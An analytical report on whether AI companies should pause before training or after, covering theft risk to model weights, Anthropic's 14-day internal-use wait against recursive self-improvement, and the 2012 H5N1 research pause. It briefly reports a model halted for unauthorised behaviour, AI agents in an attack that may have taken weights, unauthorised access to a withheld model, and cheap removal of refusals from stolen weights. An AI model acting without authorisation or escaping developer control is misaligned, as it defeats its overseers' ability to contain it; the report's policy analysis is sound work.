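In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous. According to Freedom Bunker, a group on the chat service Discord got into the model on the first day. Tech Trenches also writes that an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement. Both accounts are second-hand and come from critics of Anthropic. They describe access that Anthropic could cut off, and neither claims that anyone copied the weights.

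Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On 9 June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. How much Anthropic lost by waiting depends partly on whether its staff could use Mythos throughout those months. If they could, the company gave up sales but kept the model's help with research, so its lead in products would have shrunk more than its lead in research.

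OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Halting the rollout would not by itself have restricted the model's use inside OpenAI. Unauthorised behaviour is at least as good a reason to restrict that use, because the model could do more damage to OpenAI's own systems from inside the company.

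OpenAI could also have kept the base model and given it different reinforcement learning, which would avoid the cost of another pretraining run. According to Diario TI, OpenAI had a GPT-6.2 Astra, rated High for self-improvement, by the end of November. The name suggests that the two models are closely related, but it doesn't prove that they share a base model. If they do, OpenAI withheld one version while it continued to develop the same underlying weights.

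OpenAI had halted some internal use that summer, first after the Hugging Face attack and then when it found that Astra might be Critical. Both restrictions depended on how and where staff used a model, so other uses could continue.

Anthropic, by contrast, limited internal use of one model while testing continued, IANS reports. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes this as delaying the "full internal deployment" of a frontier model, which suggests that some staff already had access. The delays Amodei called costly affected both internal and commercial launches, Scripps News reports. Internal use brings in no sales, so what Anthropic lost from the internal delays was presumably the model's help with its work.

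### Whether this is still a pause

Whether a company has paused depends on which danger it wanted to prevent. If it was worried about misuse by customers, withholding the model is enough. If it was worried about theft, internal use exposes the weights less than a public service would, but more than storage would. If it was worried about the next, more dangerous model, internal use may speed up that model's development.

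A company that gives a withheld model to all its staff and agents has paused release but not development. It comes closer to a full pause if it allows only safety work on an isolated cluster, because few people can then reach the weights and the model does little to speed up the development of its successor. Putting the weights in cold storage stops all use of the model, including the research that might make it safe enough to release.

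Anthropic does not claim to have stopped. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC. Outsiders may still misjudge the company's progress if they go by the products it sells. Freedom Bunker reported that, in late November, people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said both companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything they had shipped. The claim is anonymous and second-hand. If it is right, the model weights most valuable to a thief are those of models that customers have never used.

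### The 14-day rule and the longer legal wait

Under Anthropic's trial rule, a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not assist research on more capable models for 14 days. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities and would exempt safety work. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He fears a similar chain reaction, recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models that build better ones in turn. He says today's models can't yet do this without people but may be able to in the near future.

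A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of W days costs:

days lost = W × (1 − 1/s)

With a new model that doubles their speed, researchers could do in seven days what now takes them 14, so the wait sets them back seven days. The table shows the delay for other speedups.

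| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows research very little while each new model is only slightly more useful than the last, but slows it more as models take over the work. Suppose models eventually build their successors in 10 days without human help, and only the newest model is good enough to do it. Without a wait, a company could go through 36 generations in a year. A 14-day wait would cut this to 15, and a 90-day wait to three. Amodei argues that even a short wait helps because it prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

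The wait also gives researchers time to examine the model, though 14 days may not be enough. In the earlier detection lag example, training ended on 20 March and testers reported a dangerous ability on 10 April. A 14-day wait would have ended on 3 April, a week before the report. A 60-day wait would have lasted until 19 May, four days after the company's more secure storage was ready.

However, the rule does little to prevent theft during the wait, because it restricts what staff use the model for but not where the weights are stored or who can access them. Only testers and safety researchers need the model during this period, so Anthropic could reduce the exposure by keeping each new model on its restricted clusters until the wait ends. Accounts of the essay don't include such a requirement.

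### Objections to the waiting rules

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic checks the 14 days. The company has not promised to record or publish which jobs use the new model, and it decides for itself what counts as safety work. The blog supports its criticism with Amodei's own statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei means this as an argument for a law, and Diario TI notes that he admits the trial is much shorter than what he wants the law to require.

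Checking the 14 days should be fairly easy. The servers that run the model can log every request, and an evaluator based in the company could inspect the logs. The evaluator would also need to see enough of the research to understand what each job was for, but thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

Judging what counts as safety work is harder. If staff use the new model to build a program that spots errors in a model's reasoning, safety researchers could use it to catch deception, but the reinforcement learning team could also use it to train a more capable model. Amodei suggests in his essay that an evaluator could judge such cases, according to Tech Trenches. Restricting both the exempt work and how staff use its results would help, at least until the wait ends.

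A legal wait would also need a clear starting point and a clear measure of capability. If it applied only to models at least 10% more capable than the last, a company could train four in a row, each 8% more capable than the one before, and end up 36% above where it started without ever having to wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. It would also have to decide when training ends, because developers keep training their models after they start using them, and an unfinished checkpoint may already be good at research.

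Some critics think the proposal goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could stop it. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from new competitors. The second worry has some merit because, although the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, a small company trying to get there would face the same costs with less money.

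Others worry about losing the race. Freedom Bunker points out that 60 to 90 days is a large part of any American company's lead, since Amodei himself says that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would make all of them wait, so their order might not change much. But Chinese companies, which Amodei puts six to 12 months behind, would not have to wait. If an American company trained two new models a year and each made research 1.5 times as fast, the waits would set it back 40 to 60 days a year. A six-month lead would then last at least three years, other things being equal. If each model made research 10 times as fast, which is the kind of situation the wait is meant for, the waits would set the company back 108 to 162 days a year and use up that lead in less than two years.

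Safety advocates have the opposite complaint. Common Dreams reports that some experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. A waiting period is open to this criticism because it ends by default after a set number of days, even if researchers still know little about the model. But under Amodei's plan, a qualified agency could extend the legal wait, and regulators could block internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. No outside regulator oversees Anthropic's own 14-day rule, so on day 15 the company alone decides whether the model can start work on its successor.

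## A worked comparison of theft exposure

Theft exposure is the chance that someone steals an asset, weighted by the harm they could then do with it. It tends to rise as work on a model advances, because a thief would have less work left to finish it.

The table compares five points at which a company might stop. The times are counted from when the thief has the files, and assume the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples and a thief with 10,000 chips. Reinforcement learning could add up to eight weeks to the times for the first two points. At each point, a thief could also take everything listed in the rows above it.

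| Where the company stops | What a thief could take | What the thief must add | How soon it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | The training recipe and earlier models | 10,000 chips, terabytes of text, skilled staff and a full training run | Just over nine months, or perhaps weeks if improving an earlier model is enough |
| Halfway through pretraining | A half-trained checkpoint | The same chips, text and staff, but only half a run | About 20 weeks |
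| Before reinforcement learning | A finished base model | Practice tasks and up to 560,000 chip-days of training | Up to eight weeks, or days for abilities the base model already has |
| After testing | The finished model, its test results and perhaps a "helpful-only" version | About 25 GPUs, and cheap training to remove refusals | Days |
| During internal use | The same model on many more machines, and its answers | The same, or just a stolen password to use the model where it is | Days, or immediately with a password |

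Stopping early would keep most criminal groups from ever finishing the model, but it would delay a major state with 10,000 chips by about 11 months at most.

Internal use makes theft more likely, but the stolen weights would be just as dangerous if the company had shelved the model after testing. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, published in The Cipher Brief, argues that the real risk to American interests is the theft of models that companies develop, test and use internally, not of public products like ChatGPT. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* also sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model, but doubts that stolen weights are worth much money if openly published models are only a couple of months behind. By the same reasoning, a thief who needs nine months to build a model from a stolen recipe gains little if anyone will be able to download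 an equally good one in six.

### Published estimates of theft

Comparing the two pauses properly requires the probability of theft at each security level. No published estimates appear to be suitable.

RAND gives probabilities for single steps in an attack, but not for its five levels. Its experts gave criminal syndicates and insiders a 60% to 80% chance of succeeding with bribes. They gave standard state operations a 20% to 40% chance of getting into a network with no outside connection, and top-priority state operations a 60% to 80% chance.

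These figures can't be turned into a chance of theft. They are mostly based on an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection, and a step counts as a success if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. The chance of theft also depends on how many steps a theft takes and how many routes the thief can try. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, it succeeds 34% of the time. If the thief can try four independent routes of this kind, at least one succeeds 81% of the time.

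*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, defines each security level as a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of matching strength who tries to steal the weights in under two months. Nobody has measured whether any company meets this definition. The yearly risk would also depend on how often attackers try. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, one attempt in a year would mean a 5% risk of theft, and six in a row would mean 26%.

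Dean also reports that in a poll at a security workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. The result is worrying, but it covers the whole industry over about five years.

Forecasting sites have similar limits. In May 2026, traders in a small play-money market on Manifold, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…*, gave a 41% chance that a major developer would disclose such a theft before 2027. In September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus answered *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* and gave a 7% chance that the AI agents behind the Hugging Face attack would be confirmed to have taken any OpenAI weights. Neither question distinguishes between security levels, and both count only thefts that become public.

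Developers' policies don't fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Anthropic's policy 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its containment measures. Past cases don't provide a theft rate either, given the lack of confirmed thefts.

### One year with invented numbers

**Every probability in the rest of this section is invented.** The numbers show how the two pauses compare under stated assumptions and are not estimates of the risk at any real company.

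Suppose a planned training run would produce a dangerous model. The comparison covers the 12 months after the model would gain its dangerous ability.

One company goes ahead with the training run, discovers through testing that the model is dangerous, and then stores it under strong security. The chance that someone steals the weights during the year is 8%. Of this, 3 percentage points come from the detection lag (the time before tests reveal the danger) and 5 from the rest of the year.

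Another company plans to pause before training and relies on an early trigger, such as a forecast of the model's loss. Let q be the chance that the trigger fails to fire, perhaps because the forecast is wrong. If the trigger works, the company never trains the dangerous model, so nobody can steal it. If the trigger fails, the company trains the model, believing it is safe.

The risk then depends on what else the company has prepared. If it tests the finished model anyway and has strong security available, it faces the same 8% chance of theft as the company that paused after training. If it trusted the early trigger completely, it is unknowingly keeping a dangerous model under ordinary security, and the chance of theft is 20%.

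This gives three results:

Pause after training = 0.08

Early trigger, backed by tests and strong security = 0.08 × q

Early trigger alone = 0.20 × q

An early trigger alone is as risky as a pause after training when 0.20 × q = 0.08, so q = 0.4.

| Chance that the early trigger fails (q) | Theft risk with tests and strong security | Theft risk with the trigger alone | Theft risk with a pause after training |
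|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 6% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 3.2% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 4.8% | 12% | 8% |

An early trigger backed by a pause after training is never worse than that pause alone, because even if the trigger always fails, the company ends up with the same 8% risk. An early trigger without the backup is worse than the pause if it fails more than 40% of the time. A failure rate that high is quite possible, because no one has been good at predicting which abilities will appear at which loss.

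At q = 0.3, adding the tests and strong security cuts the risk from 6% to 2.4%. To get the same result with the trigger alone, the company would have to reduce the trigger's failure rate from 30% to 12%. The company knows, to some extent, how to test models and secure files, but it may not know how to improve its forecasts that much.

### Which inputs matter most

The formula multiplies two numbers, so halving either one halves the risk. How much a company can lower each number depends on the thief. Strong security may stop most criminals but only slightly hinder a major state. The next table keeps q at 0.3 and varies the chances of theft.

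| Likely thief | Theft risk after testing, with strong security | Theft risk if unprepared | Early trigger alone | Early trigger with tests and strong security | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 1% | 20% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.05 |
| The earlier example | 8% | 20% | 6% | 2.4% | 0.4 |
| A major state | 40% | 50% | 15% | 12% | 0.8 |

Security matters most against criminals. A company that trains the model and guards it well has a 1% risk of theft, while one that relies only on an early trigger has a 6% risk. The trigger would have to work more than 95% of the time to bring that risk below 1%.

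The early trigger matters most when the thief is a major state. Tests and strong security only reduce the risk of theft from 15% to 12%, while halving the trigger's failure rate would reduce it to 7.5% even without them. If the company trains the model on purpose and then shelves it, the risk is 40%. The case for pausing before training is therefore strongest for models that states would want to steal, as long as current security can't keep states out.

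The detection lag matters less than either of these. In the original example, keeping every new model in the most secure storage from its first day of training would at best cut the risk for a pause after training by 3 points, to 5%. It would cut the risk with a backed early trigger from 2.4% to 1.5%. The early trigger alone would then need to work at least 75% of the time to match a pause after training.

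### Security ready before training

A company should therefore have its security ready before training, even if it expects its early trigger to work. When the trigger fails, the company thinks the model is harmless, so it has little reason to strengthen its defences.

Security should also match the upper end of the forecast. Suppose a forecast gives a nine-in-ten chance that SL2 will be enough for the new model and a one-in-ten chance that it will need SL4. A company that prepares only for SL2 has a one-in-ten chance of being badly unprepared, in the case where a theft would do the most harm.

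*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) illustrates such a rule in what appears to be a fictional company memo. The company requires SL4 before it approves any training run that could plausibly produce an ASL-3 model. The word "plausibly" means the rule applies even when the company does not expect a dangerous model but cannot rule one out. Testers had found the month before that the company's defences against three kinds of attack were too weak, so it had to fix those before it could reach SL4.

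This rule could cause a long delay, because the strongest defences take so long to build. RAND advises companies that need to move up several security levels quickly to start on the slowest measures early. Gekker and colleagues say the field still has to develop specialised tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights. In the AI 2027 scenario, Dean allows about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5, even with a top-priority government effort. In his 2024 poll, 15 of 27 people disagreed that a government budget of more than $100 billion could secure a whole frontier AI project to SL5 in under six months.

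If the upper end of a forecast implies a need for protection against theft by states, the company may therefore have to wait a year or more before training. If it trains sooner, it should estimate its exposure using a figure closer to the 40% than the 8%.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that later tests always find the danger. A company that fails to forecast an ability because nobody thought of it might also miss it in testing for the same reason. Suppose the tests miss the danger half the time when the early trigger has failed, and the company strengthens its security only after a bad result. At q = 0.3, the risk with a backed trigger then rises from 2.4% to 4.2%. Strong storage from the first day of training would avoid much of this increase, because it does not depend on the tests.

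The comparison also leaves out training recipes and earlier models, which a thief can steal whichever pause the company chooses. If they add about 4 percentage points of risk in both cases, and stealing them is equally harmful, the risk is 6.4% with the backed early trigger and 12% with the pause after training. The early pause is still safer, but its risk is now just over half that of the later one, instead of less than a third.

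The risk from recipes could be much larger than that, because so little information has to leak. RAND's companion study lists 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, compared with 38 for weights. Dean counts the loss of more than one kilobyte of a month's most useful research information as a successful theft. He says that stealing secrets takes about a million times less data than stealing weights, but his own figures of one kilobyte for secrets and two terabytes for weights give a factor of two billion.

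An early trigger can also stop harmless runs. Suppose a company plans ten runs, two of which would produce dangerous models. At q = 0.3, the trigger stops 1.4 dangerous runs on average. If it also stops a quarter of the eight harmless runs, the company cancels two harmless runs, more than the number of dangerous ones. Making the trigger more sensitive would lower q but usually cause more false alarms.

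The result also covers only one year. If the company trains the model after a year's pause, it will have dangerous weights to guard. The pause will have delayed the risk, but reduced it only if the company used the year to improve its security or make the model safer.

Finally, other companies may train similar models. Suppose one competitor does so in the same year and has a 20% chance of losing the weights. If the two thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 26% when the first company pauses after training and about 22% when it uses a backed early trigger. The early trigger cuts the company's own risk by more than two thirds, but it reduces the chance that at least one model is stolen by only about a sixth.

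## The 2012 pause on H5N1 transmission research

In January 2012, 39 researchers paused part of their work on H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, because two laboratories had made versions that could spread through the air between mammals. The laboratories kept the viruses throughout the year-long pause, much as a company keeps the weights of a model it shelves after training.

### Two studies on ferrets

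H5N1 rarely infects people and does not spread easily among them, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Health officials feared that it might evolve to pass from person to person. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigated whether it could. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin-Madison and Tokyo. Each team produced a virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research.

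Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts. He called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, reviewers had approved both teams' projects in advance, and the work fitted national and international plans for flu research. But the United States had no general policy on whether scientists should make a virus that could cause a pandemic. The government asked its biosecurity advisers about the danger only after Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

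### The advice to withhold details

Those advisers were the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent panel with no power to block publication. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements from the months that followed. On 20 December 2011, NIH announced that the board had unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Board members said nobody had given such advice in the life sciences before, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

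The government passed the advice on and promised to find a secure way to give the missing details to people who needed them for public health. The board had also discussed a moratorium on communicating such results, but the researchers chose to pause the experiments instead.

### What the pause covered and what it left in place

Researchers began the pause on 20 January 2012 and planned for it to last 60 days. Epstein (2025) quotes its terms in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The signatories would do no research on highly pathogenic H5N1 "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals", and no experiments with live viruses that had already spread between ferrets. NIH and other US agencies said they would follow the same terms.

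The 2012 pause put off the creation of new viruses, so there were no new ones to guard. It also paused the use of viruses that already existed. OpenAI's hold on its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 similarly combined a pause before creation with a pause on use.

During the pause on experiments, the virus samples remained in the laboratories' freezers, and the sequence data, which correspond roughly to a training recipe, remained in the two papers and on the teams' computers. The pause also could not take back the knowledge in the papers, which had spread well beyond the two teams. Editors, peer reviewers and the board's members had read them, and in February the World Health Organization (WHO) let the 22 people at a meeting in Geneva read both in full, under tight security.

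### How the laboratories stored the viruses

Participants at the Geneva meeting discussed whether the laboratories should destroy the viruses or move them somewhere more secure, and decided against both. They reported that the samples were in well-established facilities at an enhanced version of biosafety level 3, one step below the highest level, and that no safety breach had occurred in storage. They saw no purpose in destroying viruses that would be useful for research and for tracking the disease.

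This evidence is reassuring but limited. Some of the participants had been directly involved in the work, and the clean record covered only months. Biosafety levels also mainly describe protection against accidental infection and escape, not theft. The American work had some protection against theft because H5N1 was on a federal list of dangerous agents, and government inspectors reviewed the security of laboratories that held listed agents.

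Even the defenders thought the existing rules might not be enough. The Geneva participants called for an urgent review of the conditions for future work and wanted the pause to continue until the review was finished. The US board agreed that both teams had worked under rigorous conditions, but said a virus with greatly altered properties might need stricter ones.

The argument intensified in 2014, after accidents at leading US government laboratories. Staff shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, and a mild strain of flu became contaminated with H5N1. Vials of smallpox virus also turned up, 35 years after they should have been removed or destroyed. Critics calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group demanded that scientists curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until the risks had been properly assessed. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which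 included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely.

The 2014 accidents did not involve the ferret viruses, but they happened at some of the best-equipped laboratories in the country, which weakens the argument that a good laboratory's procedures are sufficient protection.

### Why the board changed its mind

In late March 2012, the board looked at revised versions of the papers, heard from both researchers and received a classified briefing. It now voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

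The majority thought the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the information could improve the search for dangerous strains in nature. To the six dissenters, who saw the same evidence, Fouchier's viruses appeared as lethal as the original strain. They also thought the mutations might not be the ones to look for in nature.

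At least six months after the viruses were created, the experts were therefore still arguing about how dangerous they were. According to the Geneva participants, the studies had aimed only to show that airborne spread was possible, and had not measured how easily the viruses spread or how deadly they were. A pause after an AI model is trained can run into the same problem, because tests of the finished model may leave the people in charge divided over how dangerous it is.

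Secrecy had also proved impractical. Participants at the Geneva meeting concluded that nobody could quickly build a system for sharing the details with scattered health laboratories while keeping them confidential. Because the methods were not new, knowledgeable scientists could also infer much of what the journals left out.

In April, NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary had accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, but the pause on experiments continued. After nearly eight months of extensions, three of the leading researchers argued that the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". In January 2013, the original 39 signatories and one more declared the pause over.

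### The call to defer experiments in 1974

When the board's members explained their advice in January 2012, they compared the situation to the early days of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and 10 colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that could produce bacteria with new combinations of toxin or antibiotic resistance genes, or with DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. The deferral lasted until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions in February 1975. NIH turned these into guidelines the following year.

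Berg and his colleagues asked for the delay before anyone had made the organisms they feared most. Some recombinant bacteria already existed, and the basic technique was public, so a determined laboratory could have gone ahead. But the deferred experiments had produced no samples to guard or destroy, so the delay was much more like cancelling a training run than the H5N1 pause was.

Stopping that early meant acting on a guess. Many of the deferred experiments later seemed less dangerous than scientists had feared, and NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years. The delay was short, so this mistake did little harm. Stopping early also means that nobody can point to a disaster the deferral prevented. The ferret studies, by contrast, produced evidence that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but they also left two stocks of virus that needed protection.

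### How far the comparison with AI models holds

A virus is hard to copy without a laboratory, and a thief would have to carry a sample out of the building, keep it viable and know how to grow more. A thief can copy a model's weights over a network in a couple of days, and every copy is perfect. Either theft can leave nothing obviously missing, because the thief can take only part of a sample, or copy a file and leave the original. But a laboratory can restrict who enters a room, while a company that is using its model has to keep the weights on networked computers.

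The comparison is weakest on how easily someone could recreate the dangerous item from written information alone. If the Geneva participants were right, a skilled virology laboratory could have used familiar methods to work out most of what it needed from a redacted paper, so guarding the freezers would not have stopped it. Someone who steals only a training recipe still has to carry out a huge training run. Not creating the weights, or guarding them, therefore denies a thief more than locking up the ferret viruses did. This makes the case for pausing before training stronger than the H5N1 history alone would suggest.

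A stolen virus could do harm sooner than a stolen model in one respect, since it needs no data centre and can escape by accident. But nobody knew whether the ferret viruses would spread among people, and a thief who released a contagious flu could not control whom it infected or keep it from their own side. Most criminals and states would have little use for it. A thief can run a stolen model within days, aim it at chosen targets, and keep using it unnoticed. Because many more organisations would want a stolen model, the good security record of a few flu laboratories is a poor guide to how safe a shelved model would be.

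An inspector can watch a laboratory destroy its virus samples, but only the samples the laboratory knows it has, as the smallpox vials show. Once the sequence is public, someone may also be able to make the virus again. Deletion of a model's weights is harder to verify, because there can be many more copies and developers have no accepted way to prove that they have deleted them all. But a deleted frontier model may be harder to recreate than a virus, because rebuilding it would take another large training run.

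### What the pause achieved

The signatories appear to have kept to the pause and made no more viruses of this kind for a year, and there is no public record of a breach. The pause also gave the WHO time to meet and the board time to reconsider. NIH drafted rules for funding such research and discussed them with flu scientists from several countries at a workshop in December 2012. The researchers cited that workshop as a reason to end their pause in January 2013, and the rules came into force the next month.

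It's harder to say how much of this would have happened without the pause. The papers had caused a worldwide controversy before it began, and governments were under pressure to respond. Epstein points out that the broader US policy of March 2012 revived the board's 2007 recommendation and did not directly address the H5N1 dispute.

The pause did not make the existing viruses or findings any more secure. The viruses stayed in the same places, and both papers were published while the pause was still in force. No theft or escape of these viruses is known, but that reflects how the laboratories stored them, and perhaps how few people wanted them, not the pause. The pause was also planned for 60 days and lasted six times as long. A company that expects to shelve a dangerous model for a few weeks should plan to guard it for much longer.

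### Moving the review ahead of the experiment

In March 2012, the board concluded that officials should spot such research early, not after scientists had done it, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication". US policy has since moved in that direction, mostly through the government's power to refuse funding.

| Date | Research affected | When the government steps in |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Work with 15 listed germs and toxins that could have any of seven dangerous effects | When scientists propose the work, and again in progress reports |
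| February 2013 | Work likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | Before funding, with a review above the agency that would pay |
| October 2014 | Work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals | Funding stops until a new policy is ready |
| December 2017 | Work likely to create, use or transfer an enhanced virus or other germ that could cause a pandemic | Before funding by the health department |
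| May 2024 | A somewhat broader version of the same group | Before funding by any federal agency, from May 2025 |
| July 2026 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research on any biological agent | Before the application; the government will not fund it at all |

Epstein writes that the March 2012 policy would have covered the ferret studies if it had existed when the two teams proposed them. The 2013 rules went further by setting seven conditions. Epstein considers the first the most important. It allowed scientists to make a virus only if nature could plausibly produce it too, because otherwise the research would create the danger it was meant to guard against. The 2024 policy dropped this condition, and he finds that hard to explain.

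From 2017, the trigger depended on what an experiment was likely to produce, regardless of which germ the scientists started with. This resembles a capability threshold for an AI model and has the same weakness. Some researchers objected that they could not know a new virus's properties before making it. Epstein answers that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a forecast, because it makes no sense to finish the experiment to find out whether it should have been done.

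However, the forecast helps only if somebody makes it. The health department reviewed four proposals under the 2017 rules in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of a third and rejected the fourth. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might fall under those rules. Some may have misunderstood the definition or worked at the same institution. If most of them were right, though, nearly all of the dangerous work went unreviewed, which in the earlier theft calculation would correspond to an early trigger that fails most of the time.

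NIH has also set a condition for stopping an experiment partway through. When it funded work on modified bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, it decided the project did not need the special review. But the grant required the researchers to stop and report back if a modified virus grew to more than 10 times the concentration of the original. Like an AI developer's test of a checkpoint, this condition stops the work only after the virus exists.

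### The policy of July 2026

President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, and a new policy followed on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires scientists to state in writing, before applying for funding, whether their work is or might be dangerous gain-of-function research. The government will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, and an independent body reviews uncertain cases, normally within 90 days. The ferret studies would probably be ineligible, since the banned outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible.

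The policy also applies if funded work unexpectedly turns out to be of the banned kind. The lead scientist must then halt the work immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy gives much less detail on what should happen to a dangerous organism that already exists by then.

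Scientists still classify their own work first. Funding agencies check their statements, and the independent body may audit up to 25% of the proposals in which scientists report no danger. A wrongly classified proposal that gets past the funding agency therefore has at least a 75% chance of avoiding a random audit. This system is better than relying on the scientist alone, but it depends heavily on the agency's check.

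Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the American debate, reports that even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage research on infectious diseases in general. The 2025 halt gives her worry some support, since about half of the 40 projects it suspended concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

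The new system was not fully working in early December 2026. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the system's starting date, but that date matches the policy's 120-day deadline for listing foreign organisations of concern. Agencies have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to explain how they will apply the rules, and none appears to have done so yet. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they do and the review body exists.

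NIH is also replacing the guidelines that grew out of the 1974 deferral. The new draft, which it opened for comment in August (NIH, 2026), would cover all biological hazards and ease the rules for low-risk work.

A privately funded laboratory that receives no federal money can still do the banned research. The July policy only encourages such laboratories to adopt similar checks, though failing to do so may affect their chances of later federal funding. In November, Jones Day (2026), an American law firm, noted that a new law would be needed to cover all of this research.

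## The arguments for stopping earlier and for stopping later

The American government's main way to stop dangerous virus research is to refuse to fund it. AI companies raise their own money, so a government that wanted to stop them early would have to control something else. In most proposals for a halt, that is the chips used to train frontier models, and one of the main arguments for stopping before training is based on controlling them.

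### Why training is easier to restrain than use

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues roughly as follows:

1. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and governments can find and inspect a site that large.
2. Running the finished model takes only a few chips, which could be almost anywhere.
3. To contain a dangerous model, governments must therefore either prevent its training or watch a vast number of small sites.
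4. Preventing the training is much cheaper and less intrusive, so governments should step in before the model exists.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) support the first two steps. They examined what would reveal an undeclared data centre, measuring its size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Size of the site | Power it draws | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
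| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of that size |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Their estimate that satellites can find sites of 10,000 chips rests on one test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. But even the container in the last row could run four copies of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples.

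*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which governments would supervise every group of more than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even this strict rule would not contain a dangerous trillion-parameter model if it were stolen, because the thief could compress it to half its size and fit it on 13 chips.

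The tools for limiting training are also closer to ready. For readiness, Barnett and colleagues give their top grade to setting compute limits and monitoring whole data centres, and their lowest to monitoring consumer computers, which governments might have to do if a dangerous model spread widely.

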